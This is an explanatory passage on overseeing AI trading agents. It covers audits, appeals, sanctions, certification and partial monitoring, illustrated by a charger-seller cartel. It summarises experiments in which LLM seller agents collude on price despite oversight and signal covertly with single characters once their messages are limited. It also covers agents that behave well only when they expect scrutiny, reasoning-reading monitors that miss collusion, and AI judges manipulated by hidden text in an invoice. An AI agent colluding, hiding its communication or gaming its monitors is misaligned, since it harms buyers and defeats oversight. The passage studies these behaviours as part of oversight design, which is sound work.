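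The older Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, is specifically for businesses that sell through platforms. A platform must give the seller reasons by the time a suspension takes effect, and usually 30 days' notice before it closes an account permanently. If it reverses its decision, it must reinstate the seller without undue delay. Trade associations can go to court to enforce these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation because newer laws contain many similar rules, so sellers may have to rely more on the Digital Services Act.

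Figures on the outcomes of appeals come mainly from social media. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified dispute bodies, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in most of the cases it decided, often by default because the platform had not sent it the disputed post. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so these results don't show that most platform decisions are wrong. They are also weak evidence about suspended sellers, whose cases may depend on invoices and sales data.

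These rules cover decisions by platforms. If a competition authority fined the phone-case seller, she would have to use the courts or whatever appeal the authority's own law provides.

### Routes that outsiders can find

Someone harmed by an AI agent has to find out where to complain before she can challenge an overseer for ignoring her. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for ways to object in 63 public documents about AI agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks). One person judged how clearly each document described various functions, including this one. A way to object counted as clear only if it led to a review or a remedy, so a feedback form alone was not enough.

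| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The only clear route for contesting a decision came from a general design for contestable AI, not from a working agent system. The row covers challenges by anyone, including the agent's own user, so at most one document clearly offered a route to outsiders.

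Nobody independently checked the coding of the documents. The sample also isn't representative, because Shi and DiFranzo chose unusually detailed documents. Researchers writing a paper about a coding agent have little reason to describe an appeals procedure, and some companies may have procedures that they don't publish. The counts still fairly indicate how little an outsider could learn from these documents.

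Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action an identifier that anyone affected can quote. In the charger market, the identifier could appear on the buyer's receipt. A reviewer could use it to find the agent and its pricing records, so the buyer would not need to see the seller's logs or even know that an agent had set the price.

### When the public disputes a rule

Individual complaints are a poor way to challenge a rule. Cohen and Suzor argue that to contest companies' decisions about AI, the public needs independent information, separated powers and the capacity to organise.

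The consumer group that objects to the $15,000 threshold would need to pay for a statistical study of charger prices, which might cost $6,000. No single buyer would spend that much to recover $2, but the 10,000 people who buy a charger each month could fund the study for 60 cents each. The group would also need someone other than the marketplace to decide whether the rule should change. Finally, it would need access to the price records, because a summary written by the marketplace might leave out evidence that supports the group's case.

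Cohen and Suzor cite Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used automated calculations to demand repayments that many welfare recipients did not owe. Its errors came to light through individual complaints, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation and parliamentary inquiries, followed by a royal commission. This supports their case for having several routes for contesting decisions, since a body that dismisses one complaint may respond to pressure from elsewhere. But their argument rests on democratic theory and examples, so it doesn't establish how much each condition improves decisions.

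The twenty sellers can also organise much more easily, since each has far more at stake than any buyer. If any organised group can bring a challenge, most challenges might therefore come from the cartel's trade association. The marketplace could offset this by refunding the consumer group's $6,000 if its challenge succeeds.

### Juries and automated courts for agents

Ordinary courts are too slow for many disputes between AI agents. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes decentralised adjudication, in which no single authority controls the judges. Its main model is Kleros, an online court that runs on a blockchain and selects jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and the others lose part of their deposit. The losing side can pay for an appeal to a larger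 jury.

In an early test, Kleros offered a reward to anyone who could get a picture that clearly showed a cat onto a list reserved for dogs. One entrant got a picture of a white cat in snow onto the list, but Kleros refused to pay because the cat was not clear enough, and its jurors agreed. Chaffer and colleagues see this as a way for people to settle what a vague rule means through open challenge. However, Kleros had set the challenge and stood to pay the reward, and it also supplied the court.

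Jurors, like auditors who are paid to agree, may vote for whatever they expect the others to choose. If each juror is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time with three jurors and 97% with seven. If the jurors are copies of one AI model and make the same mistakes, appealing to a larger jury costs more without making the decision more accurate.

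Chaffer and colleagues also describe a three-level proposal associated with Google DeepMind. AI overseers watch agents in real time, automated controls can pause or isolate an agent while preserving the evidence, and human experts handle cases that are new, complex or especially serious. This system would quickly stop the agent with the false buy orders. But the phone-case seller's suspension, though serious for her, is routine for everyone else, so her case might never reach a person.

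AI judges can also be manipulated. For example, a seller could submit an invoice with hidden text telling the judge to rule in her favour. Chaffer and colleagues have not tested these designs on disputes between agents. The designs also focus on the parties to a transaction, so charger buyers would still need standing to complain about a price they had agreed to pay.

### Appeals that stall enforcement

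Guilty sellers can appeal just to delay a sanction. If the sanction takes effect only after the appeal, a four-month delay is worth $4,000 to each charger seller. Rich firms can already pay lawyers to prolong a case, but AI agents could make this affordable for almost anyone. If an agent drafts 1,000 objections overnight and each takes half an hour to review, the marketplace needs 500 hours of staff time.

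A fee that the overseer refunds to successful appellants discourages weak cases more than strong ones. With a $300 fee, an honest seller who has a 90% chance of winning expects to lose $30, while a colluder with a 10% chance expects to lose $270. But if the delay is worth $4,000 to the colluder, appealing is still profitable. The fee would have to be more than $4,400 to change that, and the phone-case seller might be unable to pay that much in advance.

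The marketplace would do better to remove the colluders' gain from delay by continuing to hold $2 from each sale in escrow during the appeal. A small fee is then enough to discourage most hopeless appeals, and the marketplace can waive it for sellers who can't afford it.

The reviewer can also require each side to present all its arguments at once, within a page limit. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. A user who acts in obvious bad faith may also have to cover the platform's costs in an out-of-court dispute. In an agent market, the independent reviewer should decide what counts as abuse, because an overseer could silence critics by calling their complaints abusive.

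Appeals should be limited per decision rather than per person. One appeal per suspension is reasonable, but a quota of three appeals a year would fail an honest seller whom a faulty screen flagged every week, because she would run out in three weeks even if she won every appeal.

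## Partial monitoring compared with full monitoring

Few marketplaces can pay for a registry, audits, separate judges, a second overseer and quick appeals at once, so most will start with an incomplete system. It may miss some agents, venues or records, or it may lack a whole part, such as sanctions. Checking a small random sample can often make up for limited coverage, but a missing part may make all the others useless.

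A monitoring arrangement covers less when it exempts sellers with monthly sales below $15,000 or keeps each exchange's log separate. The table shows what can happen when part of the monitoring is missing.

| What the marketplace has | What it lacks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Sanctions | The overseer can prove collusion, but each seller keeps its extra $1,000 a month |
| Fines on seller accounts | Tracing to owners | An owner abandons the fined account and opens another |
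| Fines and bans | Appeals | Colluders pay, and so do the honest sellers whom the screen wrongly flagged |
| One body that does everything | Separate roles and a second overseer | Enforcement works until that body gains from looking away |

### How one weak link affects the rest

Suppose the overseer has a 0.6 chance of tracing a charger seller's actions to their owner, a 0.5 chance of detecting the collusion and a 0.8 chance of collecting a sanction. If the three are independent, the chance p that a colluding seller pays in any month is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. A $5,000 sanction then costs the seller $1,200 on average, more than the $1,000 it gains, so the deterrence condition holds.

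If the chance of tracing falls by half, p is 0.12 and the expected loss is $600. Collusion is profitable again, although detection and sanctions work as well as before. To restore deterrence, the marketplace has to get p back to 0.2 or raise the sanction.

| Change after tracing falls to 0.3 | p | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | $600 |
| Sanctions become certain | 0.15 | $750 |
| A second, independent overseer raises detection to 0.75 | 0.18 | $900 |
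| Detection becomes certain | 0.24 | $1,200 |
| The sanction rises to $9,000 | 0.12 | $1,080 |

If the probability of tracing falls below 0.2, even perfect detection and guaranteed sanctions are not enough, and only a larger sanction can help. If it falls to zero, even a $1 million sanction has no effect because nobody ever pays it.

Improving the least reliable step usually helps most. With the original figures, adding 0.1 to the chance of detection raises p by 0.048, compared with 0.04 for the same increase in tracing and 0.03 for sanctions. A marketplace that already collects most of its fines should therefore spend its next dollar on finding misconduct, unless that is much more expensive.

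### Where this calculation misleads

Averages can hide the sellers that monitoring fails to deter. Suppose half the colluders are careless, with a 0.9 chance of being traced and a 0.8 chance of being detected. The other half use borrowed accounts and vary their prices, so their chances are 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, but the careless sellers expect to lose $2,880 a month and the careful ones only $240, so the careful ones keep colluding.

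The links also affect one another. *Informed Enforcement* reports that once air pollution monitors were running in China, local officials took more action against polluting firms and chose their targets better. Better detection in the charger market might similarly make the overseer more willing to impose sanctions, and p would then rise by more than calculated.

Larger sanctions can reduce auditing without reducing collusion. Suppose an audit costs the overseer $200, catching a colluder is worth $1,000 to it, and every audit of a colluder succeeds. Auditing is then worthwhile only if at least a fifth of sellers are colluding. If the sanction is $5,000, sellers stop colluding once the overseer audits more than a fifth of them. The two sides settle where a fifth of sellers collude and the overseer audits a fifth. Doubling the sanction halves the audits needed to deter sellers, so the overseer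 audits a tenth, and a fifth of sellers still collude.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this "paradox of penalties" to an AI model and the auditor that checks its work. An overseer can avoid the paradox by committing to a fixed number of audits, whatever it expects to find. If it can't commit credibly, it can delegate the audits to someone who is rewarded separately for doing them, although the auditor and the seller may then collude.

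Separated roles, several overseers and appeals do not appear in the product of p and S, but they work partly by keeping the real values of both close to the stated ones. A captured overseer might detect half of all colluders on paper but none of those who pay it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* looks at outside firms that run pollution monitors for Chinese cities, and finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signs related contracts with the firm running its monitors. If the contracts bought favourable readings, the monitors became less useful even while they kept running.

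Appeals can restore the deterrence that false alarms weaken. If the overseer fines an honest seller in 5% of months, a colluder that reforms saves $950 a month in expected fines, less than the $1,000 it gains by colluding. An appeals body that cleared four in five of the honest sellers fined would raise the saving to $1,150, provided it didn't also clear colluders.

### Random audits and predictable gaps

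Limited reach weakens deterrence less if sellers can't predict whom the overseer will check. Suppose it audits 100 of the 1,000 sellers at random each month. It has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the twenty charger sellers (1 − 0.9²⁰). If that audit leads it to the other nineteen, p is 0.88 × 0.24 ≈ 0.21, and a $5,000 sanction is still just enough to deter them.

At $200 each, the audits cost $20,000 a month, compared with $200,000 for auditing everyone. The $20,000 is as much as the charger cartel takes from buyers, so the audits pay for themselves only if they deter other misconduct too. They also work only if the marketplace has registered all twenty sellers and kept their records.

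A seller who cheats alone is much harder to deter this way. The chance of an audit is only 10%, so p falls to 0.024, and the sanction has to be about $42,000 to offset a gain of $1,000. Auditing old records helps against one-off misconduct. If someone cheats once in March, the chance that at least one audit includes that month is 10% when each audit covers only the current month, and 72% when each covers the previous twelve months.

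The theory of random audits is less developed for cases where the auditor may be wrong. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies against agents that respond strategically, but leaves audits with noisy or partial results for future work. A regret audit that relies on a guess about the seller's costs is an audit of this kind.

How the overseer spreads a sample also matters. Suppose there are ten marketplaces with 1,000 sellers each, and an overseer can run 1,000 audits a month. If it picks one marketplace at random and audits everyone there, it has a 10% chance of reaching the charger cartel. If it audits a random tenth of the sellers in every marketplace, the chance is 88%.

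#### Audits that a warning sign triggers

Monitors can also use quick checks to decide when to run thorough ones, as in Anthropic's monitoring. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested this approach on records of AI agents' actions, with a language model as the auditor.

| When the auditor ran | Unsafe records caught | Safe records wrongly flagged | Tokens used |
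|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| When untuned rules triggered it | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| When tuned rules triggered it | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

With tuned rules, the auditor caught most of the unsafe records while doing less than a third of the work of full monitoring, but it missed more than half of them when the rules were untuned.

Agents may also learn to exploit a trigger by misbehaving in ways that don't set it off. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend adding random audits, so that an agent can't get away with behaving well only when it expects scrutiny. The recommendation is untested, but the reasoning is sound. The overseer can also use random checks on unflagged agents to estimate how much its trigger misses.

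#### What happens on days without monitoring

The best evidence that misconduct moves into predictable gaps in monitoring comes from American air pollution. Under the federal Clean Air Act, some monitors take readings only once every six days. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Polluters cut back briefly when the monitors were on, especially when their city was at risk of breaking the rules. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts.

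The body being monitored may create gaps in the data itself. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a pollution monitor in Jersey City that local officials were suspected of switching off during a traffic jam in 2013. The monitor collected 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters of monitors with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. An overseer of AI agents should similarly check whether a seller's missing logs fall on days when its prices rose.

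Sellers could also move from one venue to another. If only one marketplace monitors charger prices, the twenty sellers can charge $20 there and $22 everywhere else. An overseer that measures its success only in the venues it monitors would count harm that moved elsewhere as harm it prevented. Zou's evidence is about timing, not venues, but AI agents can probably switch venues more easily than a factory can change its schedule.

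### Warnings without consequences

The cheapest form of partial monitoring is to announce that someone is watching. This can work only if agents treat the announcement as true and factor monitoring into their decisions. In the Cournot experiment, a written prohibition that mentioned possible monitoring had little effect on average.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger warning in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five AI buyers and five AI sellers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and could message each other.

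In some sessions, Agrawal and colleagues told the sellers that a new system was monitoring their messages and that colluders would lose their trading licences. An overseer agent scored the messages for collusion each round. If it gave the highest score, the sellers could send only five characters per message from then on, but none ever lost a licence. In some sessions, the sellers also received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if they didn't keep profit margins healthy.

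| Average trade price | No message from the chief executive | Message from the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | $90.52 | $96.26 |
| Oversight | $86.24 | $96.16 |

Oversight lowered the price by about $4 when the sellers were under no pressure, but by only 10 cents when they were. The sellers apparently responded more to the threat from their own company than to the overseer's. A real principal could easily include such a threat in its instructions, and an overseer that read only the messages between agents would not see it.

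The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the five-character limit on messages. After the limit took effect, some sellers tried to keep communicating with single characters such as "~" or a downward arrow, which could mean keeping the price the same or lowering it. Their prices became less alike, perhaps because five characters were too few to agree on a price.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer and colleagues, 2026) provides a purer test of warnings. Two agents set prices for 300 periods in a market with the same competitive and monopoly prices as Garra's (1.473 and 1.925). The agents ran on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Riemer and colleagues ran each condition 20 times and scored average profit from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly).

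Agents instructed to maximise profit scored 0.44. Telling them the government was monitoring their behaviour lowered the score to 0.28, but the margins of error overlap. Telling them the government was monitoring their thoughts made no difference. When the instructions also hinted at cooperating with the competitor, the warning about thoughts raised the score from 0.32 to 0.62.

Riemer and colleagues then added a "warden", a copy of the same model that could fine the firms. Collusion fell only slightly with two sellers, from 0.44 to 0.39, and rose from 0.15 to 0.31 with three. Much of this failure came from the warden's instructions, which were to fine as little as possible and leave profits almost untouched. In the two-seller market, fines took about 4% of profits, while the extra profit from high prices made up about 17%. Collusion would stay profitable even if firms were certain to receive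 a fine of that size. The fines in the Cournot experiment started at 35% of profit, so the two results are compatible.

### Eight arrangements in a simulated marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) compares more arrangements than any of these experiments. It uses a marketplace of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost one point for each unit it made and gained three for each unit it consumed of the other two goods, so it had to trade. When another agent offered a trade, it could deliver its side, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

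The agents were instructed to care only about their own points. They could message one another and remembered how earlier partners had behaved. The market ran for 200 rounds under each arrangement. In round 51, Ng and Shen added four programs that always cheated. They added four more in round 101 and another eight in round 151, when cheats made up nearly half the market.

The table shows the average honest trader's total points. "Communication only" is the baseline, and each of the other arrangements adds one mechanism to it.

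| Arrangement | How it works | Rounds 1–50 (no cheats) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes the trade if both sides ask it to | 359 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents drop some partners, request others and see reputation scores | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automated monitoring and sanctions | A program warns, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can only warn one another | 318 | 1,209 |
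| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed deal pays six points to its partner | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 1,105 |
| Paid complaints | A victim pays one point to file, and a guilty agent pays five | 206 | 852 |
| Costly peer punishment | An agent spends one point to take three from another | 189 | 685 |

Four of the seven mechanisms left honest traders worse off than communication alone. Contracts seem to have failed because they were cumbersome. Agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the baseline, and broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

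The other failures are harder to explain. Ng and Shen suggest that agents left punishment to others, and that the fee and the risk of a fine for a false complaint discouraged victims from filing. But if no agent had punished anyone or complained, honest traders should have earned about as much as in the baseline. Instead, they earned 41% less under peer punishment and 35% less under paid complaints during the first 50 rounds, before Ng and Shen had added any cheats.

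*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute tokens to a common pool and can pay to punish one another. In an earlier study with people, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Among AI agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. The agents may have punished the wrong targets, as they often punished the most conspicuous contributors. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no difference, so the cost of the sanction seems to have mattered more than its name.

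Automated monitoring and sanctions come closest to third-party policing. Ng and Shen adapted the design from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. A program checks each agent's last five rounds for frequent cheating, low production, few completed trades or repeated cheating of the same partner. This design matched the baseline while there were no cheats and ended about 7% ahead of it. It also distributed the gains most evenly.

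The simulated arrangement is partial because it lacks a second overseer, separate roles and any way to appeal. It apparently did some good, but the simulation made the overseer's job easy because the program had exact information about who had cheated whom, fines took effect automatically, and the cheats did not try to hide.

Mediation ranked first because it prevented cheating instead of monitoring it. When both sides used the mediator, neither could take what the other offered and give nothing in return. Mediation would not have helped the charger buyers, because a mediator would still have delivered each charger at the agreed price of $22. All the mechanisms in the simulation targeted agents that cheat their own trading partners, so they may rank quite differently at preventing harm to outsiders.

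Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once and with one model, so a 7% lead could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for peer punishment earning barely half the baseline's points. They also attacked the mediated market with AI agents built to sabotage it. The attacks did some damage but didn't make the market collapse. One of them left honest traders better off, which is another sign that single runs vary. Ng and Shen didn't test combinations of arrangements, so paid complaints might still be useful alongside automated monitoring.

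### Certifying agents before they trade

Riemer and colleagues would rather keep collusive agents out of the market. They argue that the usual evidence of intent fails with reasoning agents, because a firm's instructions may be innocent and the agent's written reasoning may look the same whether or not it is colluding.

To test the agents' reasoning, the researchers altered the model's internal calculations to push it towards competition or collusion. This moved the average price from 1.49 to 1.77. An AI judge that read the agents' reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and none of seven judge models tracked the change in behaviour. An overseer that collected only reasoning records could therefore have complete logs and still miss the collusion.

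They propose testing how an agent behaves and requiring the firm that uses it to show that the agent competes. The test scenarios would be secret and change often. The agent would face copies of itself as well as known colluders and competitors, and would have to set sensible prices near the competitive level. A certificate would cover one fixed set of instructions, and changing the instructions or retraining the model would void it.

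Riemer and colleagues reject the objection that the law should let software collude tacitly because it generally lets people do so. They reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is hard for people to sustain, and that AI agents remove this difficulty. Their reply depends on how readily agents collude in real markets, which their experiments can't establish. They argue that simple simulations probably understate the risk, since real markets offer more ways to coordinate. But their own results suggest the opposite for at least one feature, the number of sellers, since collusion was much weaker with three sellers (0.15) than with two (0.44).

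The choice of model matters even more. When the small DeepSeek model was told to avoid collusion, its average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, which hurt buyers and also reduced profits. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 with the ordinary instruction to maximise profit and zero when told to avoid collusion, so one sentence was enough for that model in this market. Certification might then be cheap for firms with good models. The result also undermines the claim that reasoning agents in general will collude unless someone retrains them.

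Certification also needs monitoring, because if a change of instructions voids the certificate, someone has to notice the change. An agent that recognises a test may compete during it and collude afterwards. Certifying only a few sellers might not make a market competitive, since Riemer and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on prices when they altered only one of three agents.

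The two approaches are better seen as complements, although certification would change what the monitor has to do. Suppose certification kept out 16 of the 20 colluders and competitive sellers took their places. The price screen described earlier would then flag about 4 colluders and 50 honest sellers. Only about 7% of its flags would be correct, compared with 27% before. The marketplace would have less misconduct but would need to investigate each flag even more carefully before punishing anyone.

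### When an improvement makes things worse

Economists have a general reason to be wary of adding monitoring one part at a time. In their 1956 theory of the second best, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if a market can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may not improve the outcome and can make it worse.

Public price records help an overseer that can punish collusion, but without sanctions they mainly make a cartel more stable by exposing members' secret discounts.

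Securities law provides some evidence from real markets. *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) found that when some countries banned insider trading but did not enforce the ban, the cost of equity rose, meaning that investors demanded a higher return for holding shares. In the paper's theory, some people obey a law even when nobody enforces it, and those who ignore it then behave worse. Unenforced rules in a marketplace might similarly restrain honest sellers and leave more profit for the rest.

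The effect of enforcement also varies by country. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness* covers 48 countries from 1980 to 2003. After a country first enforced its insider trading law, share prices reflected more information about individual companies, but mainly in developed markets. The change was insignificant in emerging markets, though enforcement there made some private information public and reduced the cost of equity. Countries differ in many ways besides their laws, so neither study proves that a missing part caused the poor results.

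Chen and colleagues showed the same dependence more directly in a simulated prediction market, where they improved different functions in different orders. Making it as easy as possible to trade added 0.37 to the market's overall score when done first and nothing when done last. Better information added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when last. Testing one part alone could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of its value in a complete arrangement.

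No published experiment appears to vary tracing, plurality, separation and contestation independently. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) compares simulated governments of AI agents under communist, socialist and federal templates. Each template changes many features at once, so a difference in corruption can't be attributed to any one of them. AgentCity's planned experiment also compares packages of features.

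*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) comes closer to testing contestation. It compares rules for when a reviewer can overrule the agent that made the original decision, using two models and two artificial subject areas. No rule was best in every case. Giving the reviewer an explicit list of possible actions stopped one model from making correct decisions wrong, but that model also started to decline useful corrections. An appeals body could likewise become so cautious that it leaves mistakes in place.

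### First steps or false assurance

The case for starting with a partial arrangement is strongest for record-keeping. A marketplace that begins logging prices in January can use them in July, when it gains the power to fine sellers, but it can't collect prices it never recorded. The marketplace can also use the records to see how common misconduct is, which helps it decide whether an overseer is worth paying for.

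Detection can sometimes work without formal sanctions. For the Nasdaq dealers, publicity was a sanction because they had reputations and customers to lose. The twenty charger sellers might care less about publicity, since most shoppers have never heard of them.

However, partial monitoring can make people less careful. Suppose the marketplace displays a "monitored for fair prices" badge but cannot punish anyone. If 1,000 careful shoppers a month used to buy their chargers elsewhere for $20, and the badge persuades them to pay $22, together they spend an extra $2,000 a month. Ruan and Zhang similarly warn that a harmful agent economy could use the audit trails in their own design to look legitimate.

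Deposits may also cost honest sellers money without protecting anyone. A $5,000 deposit from each of the 1,000 sellers would cost them a total of $25,000 a month in interest, more than the charger cartel takes from buyers. That may be worthwhile if the deposits deter several cartels, but the money is wasted if the overseer can never seize a deposit. Even logs have a drawback, because they expose the private affairs of the agents' owners.

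These arguments each support particular parts of a monitoring system, not partial monitoring in general. A marketplace can reasonably register sellers and keep confidential logs before it has an overseer with power to act, because both are hard to add after the event. It should not collect deposits until someone can seize them, or impose bans until someone independent can hear appeals. In the meantime, a badge that says "we keep price records" would be accurate, and shoppers would still have a reason to compare prices.
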